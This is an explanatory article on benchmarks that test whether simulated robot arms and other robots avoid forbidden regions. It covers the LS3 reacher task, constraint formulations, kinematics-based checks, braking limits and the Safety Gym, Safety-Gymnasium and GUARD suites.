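# Benchmarks that test whether simulated robot arms stay out of forbidden regions

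## The problem of moving an arm to a goal without entering a forbidden region

Safe-control benchmarks are simulated tasks that test whether a robot controller can reach a goal without entering a forbidden region, which is a set of states that the designers have declared off limits. Each task records how often the controller enters that region. Robotics researchers use these benchmarks to compare learning methods before using them on machines that can break things or hurt people.

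*LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) includes a small example of this problem. It tests the learning method it is named after, Latent Space Safe Sets, on an arm that moves in a flat plane and has two joints, like a shoulder and an elbow. The tip of the arm starts at a fixed position and must reach a goal area at the top left of the workspace without entering a large red stay-out zone. The rule applies only to the tip, which is one of several ways to define such a zone.

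The simulator is a program that computes how the arm moves under the forces on it, one short step at a time. The state is everything the simulator needs to compute the next step, which here means the angles of the two joints and the speeds at which they turn. An action is the pair of torques (turning forces) that the controller applies to the joints for one step. The controller receives an observation rather than the state. In this task the observation is a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, and because a single image does not show speed, Wilcox and colleagues supply several consecutive images together. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is usually a neural network, but in LS3 it is a planner that uses several networks to compare short sequences of actions.

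Each attempt at the task, called an episode, lasts 100 steps. At every step, the simulator gives a reward of −1 if the tip is outside the goal and 0 if it is inside. The sum of the rewards over an episode is called the return. A return of −100 means that the tip never reached the goal, and a return of −40 means that it took about 40 steps to get there. Reinforcement learning methods improve a policy by trial and error, changing it to increase the return.

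### Why a reward for success is not enough

This reward does not depend on whether the arm enters the red zone. Suppose a path straight through the zone takes 30 steps and a detour takes 45. The returns are about −30 and −45, so a method that maximises return will choose the path through the zone.

The same thing happens in larger tests. In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran ordinary reinforcement learning on Safety Gym, their suite of simulated navigation tasks, and got high returns along with many violations. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) still uses that result to motivate learning under constraints. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that a violation may be rare and catastrophic, and may not reduce to a smooth penalty that a designer can add to the reward.

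If the arm's tip enters the zone in the 2021 task, the simulator freezes the arm until the 100 steps run out. The shortcut then scores −100, which is worse than the detour, so the reward indirectly discourages entry. Wilcox and colleagues suspected that this effect was strong. For one comparison method, they tried explicit penalties of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 per violation. On the arm, the smallest worked best, and larger ones hurt task performance without much reducing violations. But freezing deters entry only when the arm would otherwise have reached the goal. Early in training, the arm would miss the goal anyway in many episodes, and it then scores −100 whether or not it enters the zone.

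Ray and colleagues gave two reasons not to rely on the obvious fix, an explicit penalty for unsafe behaviour. First, a designer cannot work out the right size of the penalty from the safety requirement before training. If the penalty is too small, the policy learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the policy may learn nothing. Second, even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not limit unsafe behaviour during training.

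Later work also found that the size of the penalty matters. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to squat without letting its base drop below 0.4 metres. A standard algorithm with a penalty matched their constrained method on both task performance and safety, provided the penalty had the right weight. That weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance.

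### Keeping cost apart from reward

The usual alternative is to keep two accounts. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task like the arm's: states, actions, a reward, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more costs, each with a limit. A cost is a number that the simulator returns at each step to record a violation, separately from the reward. Write π for the policy, r and c for the reward and cost at each step, and T for the number of steps. With a single cost the problem is:

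maximise over π: E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ]

subject to: E[ c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over all episodes the policy might produce, and d is a limit that a person chooses. For the arm, the cost can be the constraint indicator C(s), which is 1 when the state s is forbidden and 0 otherwise. The total cost of an episode is then the number of steps the tip spends in the zone.

Many papers also multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1. *Physical AI* points out that this makes later violations count for less, which is hard to justify when the forbidden region is equally dangerous at step 5 and step 95.

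Ray and colleagues argued that this form suits safety because safety requirements tend to have a saturation point. Once the cost is under the limit, lowering it further makes the system no safer in any useful sense, so training can focus on improving task performance. That is reasonable when a limit above zero makes sense. Whether it does for a stay-out zone depends on how "safe" is defined.

### Three requirements that share one word

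The word covers a good deal. Gu, Yang and colleagues, in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 2022, collected five definitions, among them never reaching a state that people have labelled unsafe and being able to reverse every error. For an arm with a forbidden region, three numerical requirements matter most. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give formulas for all of them, which in undiscounted form are:

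- A limit on expected total cost: E[ C(s₁) + … + C(s_T) ] ≤ d. The tip may spend at most d steps per episode in the zone, on average.
- A limit on the probability of any violation: P( C(s_t) = 1 for at least one t ) ≤ δ. At most a share δ of episodes may contain a violation, however long it lasts.
- No violation at any step: P( C(s_t) = 0 ) = 1 for every t. This is a state-wise constraint, a requirement that must hold at each step as opposed to on average over an episode.

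Three imaginary controllers, with invented numbers, show how these differ. Each runs ten episodes in a simulator that lets the arm continue after a violation. The example sets d to 2 steps and δ to 0.2, and treats the ten episodes as the controller's whole behaviour.

| Controller | Steps in the zone | Average per episode | Share of episodes with a violation | Cost limit (2) | Probability limit (0.2) | No violation at any step |
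|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 in one episode, 0 in nine | 4 | 0.1 | fails | passes | fails |
| B | 1 in each of the ten | 1 | 1.0 | passes | fails | fails |
| C | 10 in one episode, 0 in nine | 1 | 0.1 | passes | passes | fails |

Controller B clips the edge of the zone in every episode but meets the cost limit, while Controller A stays out of the zone in nine episodes out of ten but exceeds the limit. Which is worse depends on what the zone represents. If it is a hot surface, harm grows with time spent there, so the total matters. If it is a pane of glass, the first touch does all the damage, so B is the worst controller in the table.

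The requirements are related, though. Any episode that contains a violation has at least 1 step in the zone, so the probability of a violation cannot exceed the expected number of violating steps. Wachi and colleagues prove this inequality, which means that keeping the expected number of steps under δ also keeps the probability under δ. This guarantee is conservative. To secure a probability of 0.2 this way, a controller would have to average no more than 0.2 steps in the zone. Controller A averages twenty times that, even though its violation probability is only 0.1.

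Mestres and colleagues stress that the two limits are not equivalent, but they still use the inequality. In their experiments, training directly on the probability limit tended to stall, possibly because a single yes-or-no signal per episode provides little information. They trained on a suitably scaled total cost instead.

When the cost limit is exactly zero, all three requirements are equivalent, because a sum of zeros and ones can average zero only if violations have probability zero. *FISAR* (2020) uses this equivalence to rewrite a per-step constraint as a cumulative one, with a binary cost, no discount and a limit of zero. The objection to requiring a zero limit in every benchmark is that task performance suffers. Gu and colleagues warn that a zero limit can leave a policy with poor reward, and Wachi and colleagues observe the same tendency in formulations that demand safety with probability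 1.

Some methods take an intermediate position. *Saute RL* (2022), for example, requires the total cost to stay within its budget with probability 1, not just on average across episodes. One of its test tasks also uses a reaching arm with a red unsafe region.

The 2021 arm task uses the probability limit, as Wilcox and colleagues set out to maximise expected return while keeping the probability of a violation below a threshold. This limit suits the task because the arm freezes when it enters the zone. If the simulator recorded a violation for every frozen step, an arm that entered at step 60 would accumulate about 40 violations and one that entered at step 90 about 10, though each entered the zone only once.

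The LS3 planner enforces a looser constraint than the stated objective. On the arm task, it looks three steps ahead and rejects plans in which any predicted state has more than a 0.2 chance of being forbidden. Because this limit applies to each state separately, the chance of a violation over a whole episode can exceed 0.2. As an extreme illustration, if each of 100 steps carried an independent 0.2 chance of a violation, at least one would be practically certain. The measured rate was far lower, with the arm entering the zone in about 10 per cent of training episodes.

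### Safety during training and safety of the finished controller

That 10 per cent describes the learning process, including its early, clumsy attempts, and does not measure how often the finished controller would enter the zone. The distinction matters because reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and some of the errors are violations. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, defines safe reinforcement learning as respecting constraints "during learning or deployment", so a method could meet the definition by respecting them in only one of those phases.

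According to Wachi and colleagues, methods that limit total cost typically seek safety once training has converged and only encourage it before then, while methods built on per-step constraints typically try to guarantee it during training as well. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also divides per-step methods by whether they seek safety only after convergence or during training too.

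A controller can meet a safety limit by the end of training but exceed it while learning. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) tracked cost throughout training as well as at the end, so its results include violations that a table of final results would not show. On its Humanoid Velocity task, every method finished training within the cost limit, but all except one exceeded it while learning. One method's average overshoot was larger than the limit itself.

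*Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) discusses a training method that discourages constraint violations by randomly ending episodes in which they occur. This makes violations less likely overall, but it does not ensure that the trained policy respects the constraint in every state it encounters once it is running.

Simulators are useful for both the finished controller and the learning process. A short trial of a finished controller proves little, because a controller that violates in one episode out of ten will still produce ten clean episodes in a row about 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10). In simulation, hundreds of further episodes take only computing time. Simulation also makes crashes during learning harmless. The LS3 arm learned its task within 250 episodes. At a violation rate of 10 per cent, that many episodes would include about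 25 entries into the forbidden region, which is a lot for a real arm next to something fragile.

Ray and colleagues conceded in 2019 that unsafe exploration inside a simulator is usually no concern. They argued for measuring it anyway because they expected simulators to prove too crude for many problems, especially those involving people, and training to move to the real world. Seven years later, robots are trained both in simulation and on real hardware. Mestres and colleagues trained entirely in simulation and then ran the policies on a real humanoid and a real drone with no further training. With that approach, the violations that matter are the finished policy's. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, want safety throughout learning and tested their method on real robotic hardware as well as in simulation. Wilcox and colleagues had already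 done some of their training on a physical surgical robot, which had to route a cable around an obstacle. For training on real hardware, the number of violations during simulated training is a forecast of damage, and its accuracy depends on how closely the simulator matches the machine.

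## How a forbidden region is written into an arm task

The LS3 arm task modifies the reacher, a standard test in which a two-joint arm moves its tip to a target. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) presents the reacher as one of a set of simulated control tasks from the AI company DeepMind. Wilcox and colleagues kept the arm but changed most of the rest of the task.

| | Control Suite reacher | LS3 reacher |
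|---|---|---|
| Start | Varies between episodes | Tip always at the same point |
| Goal | Target in a random place | Fixed area at the top left |
| Forbidden region | None | Large red stay-out zone for the tip |
| Default observation | Seven numbers | Several stacked colour images |
| Reward per step | 1 in the target, 0 elsewhere | 0 in the goal, −1 elsewhere |
| Episode length | 1,000 steps | 100 steps |

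The fixed start and goal make the task narrower than the original. Tassa and colleagues never start a task from one single state, because a policy could then succeed by memorising a sequence of movements. Wilcox and colleagues fixed both on purpose, since LS3 is a method for improving at one task over repeated attempts. A low violation rate on their arm is therefore evidence only that a method learned to avoid this zone from this starting point, not that it could avoid a zone in a new place. The scores are also not comparable with reacher scores published elsewhere, because this version changes a task from the Control Suite, which Doron, Trochim and colleagues (2020) present as a fixed set of tasks in their description of the software library that contains it.

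Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues show the red zone in a picture but do not give its position or size, and their project page, *Latent Space Safe Sets (LS3)*, adds no measurements. Without them, a reader cannot work out the length of the shortest safe path or how close an efficient path must come to the zone. The calculations below use an invented arm and invented zones.

### From joint angles to a constraint indicator

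The simulator stores joint angles, while the designer draws the zone on the surface where the tip moves. Forward kinematics, which calculates where each part of an arm is from its joint angles, connects the two. Let L₁ and L₂ be the lengths of the upper arm and the forearm, θ₁ the direction of the upper arm and θ₂ the bend at the elbow. With the shoulder at (0, 0):

elbow = ( L₁ cos θ₁, L₁ sin θ₁ )

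tip = ( L₁ cos θ₁ + L₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂), L₁ sin θ₁ + L₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂) )

The two angles add up in the second line because the elbow bends the forearm away from the direction in which the upper arm already points. If the zone is a disc with centre (c_x, c_y) and radius r, and the tip is at (x, y), the constraint indicator is:

C(s) = 1 if (x − c_x)² + (y − c_y)² ≤ r², and 0 otherwise

This formula does not include joint speeds, so an arm at rest and an arm at full speed get the same value if their joint angles match.

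Papers differ on whether an indicator value of 1 marks a safe state or a violation. Wilcox and colleagues describe C as indicating whether a state satisfies the constraints, which suggests that 1 means safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025), which builds on LS3, sets the indicator to 1 for a violation, the convention used here. Confusing the two reverses every label, so anyone combining data from two papers has to check which convention each one uses first.

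During an episode, the task evaluates C on the arm's actual state. The LS3 policy receives only images, so it does not evaluate C itself. Instead, a neural network estimates the probability of a violation in the future states that the planner predicts. On a physical robot, the exact state may not be available. For their cable-routing task, Wilcox and colleagues detected contact with the obstacle from colours in the camera image.

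How often the simulator checks C also matters. A simulator usually computes several short physics steps, or substeps, for each action. Suppose a tip moves at 2 metres per second and the controller acts every 0.02 seconds. The tip then travels 4 cm between actions, and if the simulator checks C only once per action, the tip can cut across the edge of a zone undetected. The library that Doron and colleagues describe lets designers run code at every substep, which catches such brief events.

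### Tip-only and whole-arm checks

Suppose both links are 1 metre long, the upper arm points along the x-axis (θ₁ = 0°) and the elbow bends by 90°. The elbow is then at (1, 0) and the tip at (1, 1). A forbidden disc of radius 0.2 metres is centred at (1, 0.5). The tip is 0.5 metres from the centre, so it clears the edge by 0.3 metres and the indicator is 0. But the forearm runs from (1, 0) to (1, 1), through the centre of the disc.

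A whole-arm check treats each link as a line segment from a to b and finds the point on it nearest to the disc's centre c:

p = (c − a)·(b − a) / |b − a|², limited to the range from 0 to 1

nearest point = a + p(b − a)

For the forearm, p is 0.5 and the nearest point is (1, 0.5), which is the centre of the disc. The distance is zero, so the whole-arm indicator is 1. Real links have width, so a designer can add half that width to the disc's radius to account for it.

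The arm can also put its tip at (1, 1) with the upper arm pointing straight up and the elbow bent by −90°. The elbow is then at (0, 1), and the whole arm is clear of the disc, with no part closer than 0.5 metres to the disc's centre. A whole-arm constraint therefore cannot be drawn as a region for the tip, because the same tip position can be allowed or forbidden depending on the arm's joint angles.

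The LS3 reacher task checks only the arm's tip, but in the cable-routing task neither the cable nor the robot arm may touch the obstacle. An article on Robohub, a robotics website, describes a similar difference between two simulated air hockey tasks. One requires a planar robot to keep its tip away from the edges of the table, while the other forbids any collision between a Kuka arm and the table.

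A tip-only check suits a hazard that comes from the tool, such as a hot nozzle that must not pass over a component even though the links can do so safely. It is a poor test for solid obstacles or people, because an elbow can hit them too. A controller could score zero violations and still drive the forearm through the zone in every episode.

Whole-arm checks can also make a task much harder. Suppose a disc of radius 0.1 m is centred 0.5 m from the shoulder of the arm above. The upper arm touches the disc whenever it points within about 11.5° of the disc's direction, whatever the elbow angle. To move from one side of the disc to the other, the upper arm has to turn the long way round, and if the shoulder joint cannot turn that far, there is no safe path. Under a tip-only check, the upper arm can sweep across the disc as long as the tip stays out.

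### Yes-or-no labels and distances

The indicator has the same value 1 millimetre outside the zone as 1 metre outside it. A signed distance also measures how far the tip is from the edge. For a disc, it is the distance from the tip to the centre, minus the radius, so it is positive outside the zone, zero at the edge and negative inside. In the example above, it is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 metres. A designer can use it to require a safety margin, such as at least 5 cm, and a controller can use it to detect whether the tip is getting closer to the zone. Barrier functions, which some methods use to correct actions, need a graded quantity like this.

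In *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, Kiemel and Kröger (2021) compared two rewards for training policies to move the seven joints of a simulated KUKA arm as fast as possible without exceeding limits on position and speed. One reward dropped to zero when a joint broke a limit, while the other decreased gradually once a joint passed half of its limit. At 240 decisions per second, the policy trained with the all-or-nothing reward broke a limit in 52.7 per cent of 1,000 episodes, compared with 8.0 per cent for the gradual reward. At 20 decisions per second, the figures were 41.5 and 1.2 per cent.

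The gradual version also moved more slowly. At 240 decisions per second, its average joint speed was 0.51 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.71 for the all-or-nothing version. Some of its advantage probably came from keeping the joints far from their limits, and an all-or-nothing penalty with a wide margin might have had a similar effect.

One practical advantage of yes-or-no labels is that a person can mark an image as a violation without measuring the geometry of the scene. LS3 trains a network on such labels to output a number between 0 and 1. That number varies smoothly, but it reflects the network's confidence rather than a distance. A state rated 0.1 may be nearer to the zone than one rated 0.3 if the network has seen few examples from that part of the workspace.

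### Doomed states

A moving arm cannot stop instantly. Suppose its tip heads straight for the zone at speed v and can slow down by at most a metres per second every second. Stopping takes v/a seconds, and the average speed over that time is v/2, so the stopping distance is:

d = v² / 2a

At 0.4 metres per second with 2 m/s² of braking, the stopping distance is 0.16 / 4 = 0.04 metres, or 4 cm. If the tip is moving towards a wide zone at that speed and is 3 cm away, no available action can keep it out. This is a doomed state, even though the tip is still outside the forbidden region and the indicator is 0.

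The braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 0.8 metres per second, the tip takes 16 cm to stop. Any delay in the controller's response adds to this distance. At 0.4 metres per second, a delay of 0.05 seconds lets the tip travel another 2 cm before it starts to brake. Steering sometimes helps where braking does not, for example when the zone is small or the tip is heading for its edge. But turning away from a wide, flat boundary at a constant 0.4 metres per second, with the same acceleration of 2 m/s², takes v²/a, or 8 cm, which is twice the braking distance.

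A single image can't show whether the arm is doomed, because doom depends on speed. Planning only a short way ahead can also easily miss it. Stopping from 0.4 metres per second takes 0.2 seconds. If each step lasted 0.02 seconds, that would be 10 steps, but LS3 predicts only three on the arm task. A plan could then pass the check on forbidden states and still leave the arm doomed. LS3's second check may catch such plans, because it requires the last predicted state to resemble states from which the arm has completed the task before.

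Whether a benchmark contains states from which the robot can no longer avoid the forbidden region depends heavily on what its actions control. In LS3's simulated navigation task, each action sets the velocity of a point robot, so the robot can stop within one step and only random noise can carry it into the obstacle. In the block-pushing task, each action specifies a displacement. Only the third simulated task, the reacher, uses torques as actions, and Wilcox and colleagues used stacked images only for that task. They list constraints on velocity and acceleration as future work.

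Later experiments suggest that momentum makes a task harder for this kind of method. Quessy and colleagues applied LS3's procedure to a point robot that had to get around a block. The robot learned to reach the goal from 125 demonstrations when its actions set its velocity, but when they set its acceleration, it did not learn a reliable policy from any number of demonstrations they tried. They traced failures of this kind to the learned safe set, which shrank after unsuccessful episodes until the robot hardly left its starting point. When they discarded poor recent episodes from the training data, the acceleration-controlled robot also learned from 125 demonstrations. Because the original failure was that the robot did not reach the goal, it is not direct evidence that the robot entered doomed states.

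### Limits on actions that depend on the state

One way to keep an arm out of doomed states is to limit its speed near the boundary. Solving the stopping formula for v gives the highest speed from which the tip can still stop in a distance d:

v_max = √(2ad)

If the arm can brake at 2 m/s², its speed limit is 0.8 m/s at 16 cm from the zone, 0.4 m/s at 4 cm and 0.2 m/s at 1 cm.

Helwa and Schoellig (2016), in *On the Construction of Safe Controllable Regions for Affine Systems with Applications*, worked out a speed limit that depends on joint angle for an arm with one joint that may turn up to 90° in either direction. The limit is 1 rad/s up to 75° and then falls linearly to zero at 90°. They based it on a motor that can always provide an acceleration of at least 5 rad/s² in either direction. For a weaker motor that guarantees only 3 rad/s², they multiplied all the speeds by 0.75.

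The weaker motor needs a lower speed limit because the arm must stay under the sloping limit while it slows down. At the top of the slope, an arm moving at 1 radian per second must decelerate at about 3.8 rad/s², more than the 3 rad/s² the weaker motor can guarantee. Scaling the speeds to 0.75 reduces this to about 2.1 rad/s². The straight-line profile is simple to use, but it is stricter than the stopping distance alone requires. At 3 rad/s², the arm could stop from 1 radian per second within 9.5°, well inside the 15° available.

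Close to the 90° limit, their profile also restricts movement away from the limit, even though such movement is not dangerous. This is because Helwa and Schoellig wanted every state in the region to be reachable from every other without leaving the region, and an arm cannot safely reach a position right next to the limit while already moving away from it at high speed. An arm in a state outside their region may therefore still be able to avoid crossing the limit.

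The same approach was tested on a real drone that had to stay within 2 metres of a central point in one direction. The controller kept the drone in bounds when its starting speed was within the profile. In two tests, the drone started inside the permitted area but too fast for the profile, and it could not brake in time.

Limits can also apply to acceleration or torque. McGovern, Athanasopoulos and McLoone (2022), in *Set based velocity shaping for robotic manipulators*, considered an arm that follows a fixed path. Let s be its position on the path, ṡ its speed along the path and s̈ its acceleration. For each joint, the torque must satisfy:

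τ_min ≤ M s̈ + C ṡ² + g ≤ τ_max

Here M, C and g describe the effects of inertia, motion and gravity at that point on the path (this C is not the constraint indicator). The torque limits may depend on position and speed. Solving for s̈ gives a range of possible accelerations for each joint, and the arm can use only accelerations within the ranges of all its joints. At some speeds, no acceleration may be within all of these ranges, and the arm then cannot stay on the path without exceeding a torque limit.

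McGovern and colleagues used this to calculate the states from which an arm can reach its target without breaking any limit, and tested the calculation on a model of a commercial robot arm. Being able to reach the target is a stronger requirement than not being doomed, because an arm might be able to stop safely on the path but not reach the end at the required speed without breaking a limit.

Kiemel and Kröger built such limits into the action itself. At each decision, their program calculates the lowest and highest safe accelerations for each joint, a_min and a_max. The policy outputs a number m between −1 and 1, which the program converts to an acceleration:

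a = a_min + ((1 + m) / 2)(a_max − a_min)

If the safe range is from −2 to 0.5, for example, an output of 1 gives 0.5 and an output of 0 gives −0.75, so the joint slows down. The program also makes sure that at least one safe acceleration will remain at every later decision. This worked much better than penalties. Kiemel and Kröger recorded no violations in 1,000 episodes at 240 decisions per second or in another 1,000 at 20. Average speeds were also higher than with either penalty, at 0.91 and 0.88.

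The calculation handles each joint separately, which works for joint limits. A stay-out zone is harder because the elbow's position and speed affect whether the shoulder can keep turning. Any such method also requires knowing how strongly the joints can brake.

The LS3 reacher has no built-in protection of this kind. In the Control Suite version, each action can range from −1 to 1 in every state, and Wilcox and colleagues do not describe any tighter limit near the zone. This makes sense for a benchmark, because if the simulator blocked every dangerous action, even a random policy would score no violations, and the count would not measure what a method had learned.

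### What the simulator does after a violation

The designer also has to decide what happens when the tip enters the zone. LS3 freezes the arm for the rest of the episode. Recovery RL, a 2020 method that Wilcox and colleagues used as a comparison, ends the episode immediately. Safety Gym, the suite by Ray and colleagues, normally lets the episode continue and adds a cost.

The choice can change which behaviour earns the highest return. Suppose a shortcut enters the zone after 20 steps, stays in it for 5 and would reach the goal after 30, while a safe detour takes 45. With LS3's reward of −1 per step outside the goal, the results are:

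| Rule after entry | Return for the shortcut | Return for the detour | Recorded for the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the arm | −100 | −45 | One violation |
| End the episode | −20 | −45 | One violation |
| Continue and add cost | −30 | −45 | Cost of 5 |

Ending the episode when the arm enters the zone is the worst rule here for a method that looks only at the return. The arm loses a point at every step, so it can lose fewer points by entering the zone quickly. Under the original Control Suite reward, the arm earns a point for every step in the target, so the same rule discourages entering the zone. Over 100 steps, an arm that took the detour would earn 55 points, while one that entered the zone would earn none. A designer who ends episodes early therefore has to check the sign of the reward or add a penalty large enough to offset the steps saved.

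Letting the episode continue provides the most information, because it shows how long the tip stays in the zone and whether the controller can get it out again. But this is realistic only if a real arm could carry on, which is plausible if the zone is merely too hot but not if it is a pane of glass. Freezing is closer to an emergency stop. Helwa and Schoellig note that industrial systems often have one, which shuts the machine down if, for example, an arm moves into an obstacle.

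Freezing can also affect what a method learns about the arm. LS3 adds each step of an episode to its training data. If that includes the frozen steps, an arm that enters the zone at step 20 contributes about 80 nearly identical images and about 80 examples in which torque has no effect. A model trained on them could learn that the arm cannot move in the zone, which is true in this simulator but not of a real arm.

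### Penalties on top of freezing

Freezing also complicates the penalty experiment by Wilcox and colleagues, who tried five penalty sizes on two comparison methods and reported results for the best-performing size. SACfD, which starts by imitating demonstrations and then improves by trial and error, did best with a penalty of 1 on the arm task and 3 on the other tasks. AWAC, which first learns from stored data, did best with a penalty of 1 on every task.

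Larger penalties hurt SACfD without making it much safer, and Wilcox and colleagues guessed that the reward lost through freezing was already enough of a deterrent. The example above makes this plausible. Under the freezing rule, entering the zone lowers the return from −45 to −100, a loss of 55 points. If the simulator applies the penalty once per entry, a penalty of 1 increases the loss to 56, which hardly changes the incentive.

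The largest penalty tested, 20, would increase the loss to 75 and could easily make the arm too cautious. Suppose that early in training, an attempt to reach the goal succeeds in 45 steps with probability 0.1, enters the zone with probability 0.4 and otherwise runs out of time. With a penalty of 1, the average return is −100 + 0.1 × 55 − 0.4 × 1 = −94.9, which is better than the −100 for standing still. With a penalty of 20, it is −102.5, so training would favor standing still over further attempts.

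This would explain the damage to task performance, but Wilcox and colleagues did not test their guess about freezing. They did not report violation rates for each penalty or repeat the comparison with an arm that could keep moving after a violation. Even SACfD's best penalty did not keep the arm out of the zone, which it entered in 14.6 per cent of training episodes.

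## What the benchmark suites restrict and measure

The LS3 arm task has one robot, one forbidden region and one starting point. Benchmark suites collect many tasks in shared software, so researchers can test a learning method on different robots and under different restrictions. The early suites grew out of navigation research. Later suites added arms and hands, along with restrictions that can't be drawn as a zone in the workspace, such as a limit on how hard a gripper may squeeze an egg.

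### Hazards for mobile robots

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym around three mobile robots: a point that turns and slides on a plane, a car with two driven wheels, and a four-legged robot called Doggo. The robots reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding unsafe objects. Hazards are circles on the floor that a robot can pass through, but entering one is unsafe. Pillars are solid, vases are fragile, and gremlins move around. Pressing the wrong button also counts as unsafe. By default, the benchmark assigns a cost of 1 to each step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 to every other step.

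The simulator rearranges the objects at the start of each episode, so a policy can't succeed by memorising one path, as it could on the LS3 arm. The robot senses objects through simulated lidar, which gives a separate ring of distance readings for each kind of object. A policy therefore receives the positions of nearby hazards as numbers already labelled as hazards, whereas LS3 receives only pixels.

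The suite has 18 tasks with safety constraints and nine without. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25, which allows unsafe behaviour in 2.5 per cent of steps. In 2019 they compared constrained methods with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that ignored the cost. PPO-Lagrangian adds an adjustable penalty for cost. Its excess over the limit was 2.6 per cent of PPO's, averaged over the 18 tasks, but its return was only 24 per cent of PPO's. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which builds the limit into each update of the policy, had 78 per cent of PPO's return and 59 per cent of its excess cost.

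The trade-off was worst on Doggo, where plain PPO learned to walk and reach goals but PPO-Lagrangian earned a return of about zero. In 2019, it was feasible to learn to control a complicated body or to avoid hazards, but none of the methods that Ray and colleagues tried could do both at once.

Safety Gym also depended on a software library that its developers stopped updating after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) moved the suite to maintained software and added a racing car, a four-legged "ant", speed limits for running robots, and tasks in which the robot receives only camera images of places such as a construction site.

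Ji and colleagues kept the cost limit of 25 and found it easier to meet on the speed tasks than on the navigation tasks. On the speed tasks, PPO-Lagrangian reduced cost by 98 per cent and reward by 45 per cent compared with PPO. When the point robot had to reach goals among a few hazards, only four of eight constrained methods finished within the limit. Ji and colleagues write that all the constrained methods respected the limit on the speed tasks, which is true of each method's average over the six single-robot tasks but not of every task. For example, a Lagrangian version of another standard algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), ended with a cost of about 60 on the humanoid.

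### Joint limits on a robot hand

Safety-Gymnasium also includes manipulation tasks, which use two simulated Shadow Hands. These are five-fingered robot hands modelled on human ones. A ball drops near the right hand, which has to catch it and throw it to the left hand. In the basic version, the policy receives 398 numbers describing the hands, the ball and the goal, and outputs 40 actions.

The restriction applies to the forefinger. One of its joints can swing sideways from −20° to 20°, and the task called Safety Joint allows only the middle half of that range:

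C(s) = 1 if the joint angle is outside [−10°, 10°], and 0 otherwise

Safety Finger limits two more joints, which can each bend from 0° to 90° but must stay between 22.5° and 67.5°. Each limit halves a joint's range, so the three limits together allow one eighth of the finger's possible positions.

This limit defines a forbidden region in joint angles, so the check needs no forward kinematics and no decision about whether to test the tip or the whole limb. But the limit is the same wherever the hand is and whatever it touches. It could represent a worn joint that must not bend too far, and it does not protect the ball or anything else nearby.

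The main comparison by Ji and colleagues covers 54 tasks: 40 in navigation, six with speed limits for single robots and eight with speed limits for robots under shared control. None is a hand task, so the suite's main results are evidence about mobile robots. ReDMan, a separate benchmark, focuses on safe manipulation with dexterous hands.

Ji and colleagues also criticised the 0/1 cost in Safety Gym. A robot receives a cost of 1 whether it nudges a vase, sends it flying or hits several objects at once. This is the default, but Safety Gym can also report a separate cost for each kind of object. Ji and colleagues' own finger tasks have the same weakness, since a joint at 10.1° receives the same cost as one at 20°.

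### Arms among floating hazards

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) builds on Safety Gym and adds new robots, including two arms with fixed bases, Arm3 with three joints and Arm6 with six. The policy sets the torque at each joint, as in the LS3 task, but it receives readings from sensors on the links instead of images. In the basic task, the arm moves its end to a goal in three-dimensional space, and a new goal then appears elsewhere.

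The forbidden regions are floating spheres that the arm can pass through, but it receives a cost for doing so. A second type of sphere, called a ghost, drifts slowly towards the robot. An arm can stay safe from a fixed zone by standing still outside it, but a ghost can drift into a motionless arm, and an arm bolted to a table can retreat only as far as it can reach.

Zhao and colleagues defined 72 combinations of robot, task and restriction. They built every method on TRPO with the same network size, and set the cost limit to zero, which a method can meet only if it practically never touches a sphere. CPO and the Lagrangian methods seldom met this limit, even though they explicitly targeted it.

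The ranking of methods depended on the robot. On the arms, Lagrangian methods had trouble learning the task, while methods that correct individual actions did well on both reward and cost. On robots with legs or several linked segments, the Lagrangian methods were the safest but earned mediocre rewards, and the correction methods struggled, especially on the ant. This is partly because a correction method has to predict how changing an action will affect the cost. One of the two correction methods that Zhao and colleagues tested uses a linear approximation for this, which worked very well on Arm3 but badly on the ant, whose movements are much harder to predict. Rankings on Doggo or the ant are therefore a poor guide to choosing a method for an arm.

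The correction methods had an advantage, but they spent the first third of training with no constraint, collecting data for their predictions. The controllers had already violated the constraint many times before their results were measured, which would be a serious drawback for an arm that learns on real hardware.

Zhao and colleagues also report that most methods became safer relative to TRPO when ghosts replaced the hazards around the point robot. They measured this by dividing each method's cost by the cost of plain TRPO, which rose after the change. If TRPO's cost rises from 50 to 100 and a constrained method's cost rises from 10 to 15, the ratio falls from 0.20 to 0.15 even though the constrained method commits 50% more violations. A lower ratio shows that a method held up better than TRPO did, but the method may still have committed more violations than before.

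### Disturbances, people and limits on actions

The suite safe-control-gym (2022) simulates a pole balanced on a cart and simple drones, but no robot arm. Zhao and colleagues consider its dynamics very simple. It is useful because designers can write constraints as symbolic formulas, which a control method can use in its own calculations. According to Ji and colleagues, it can also disturb a robot's inputs, state and inertial properties.

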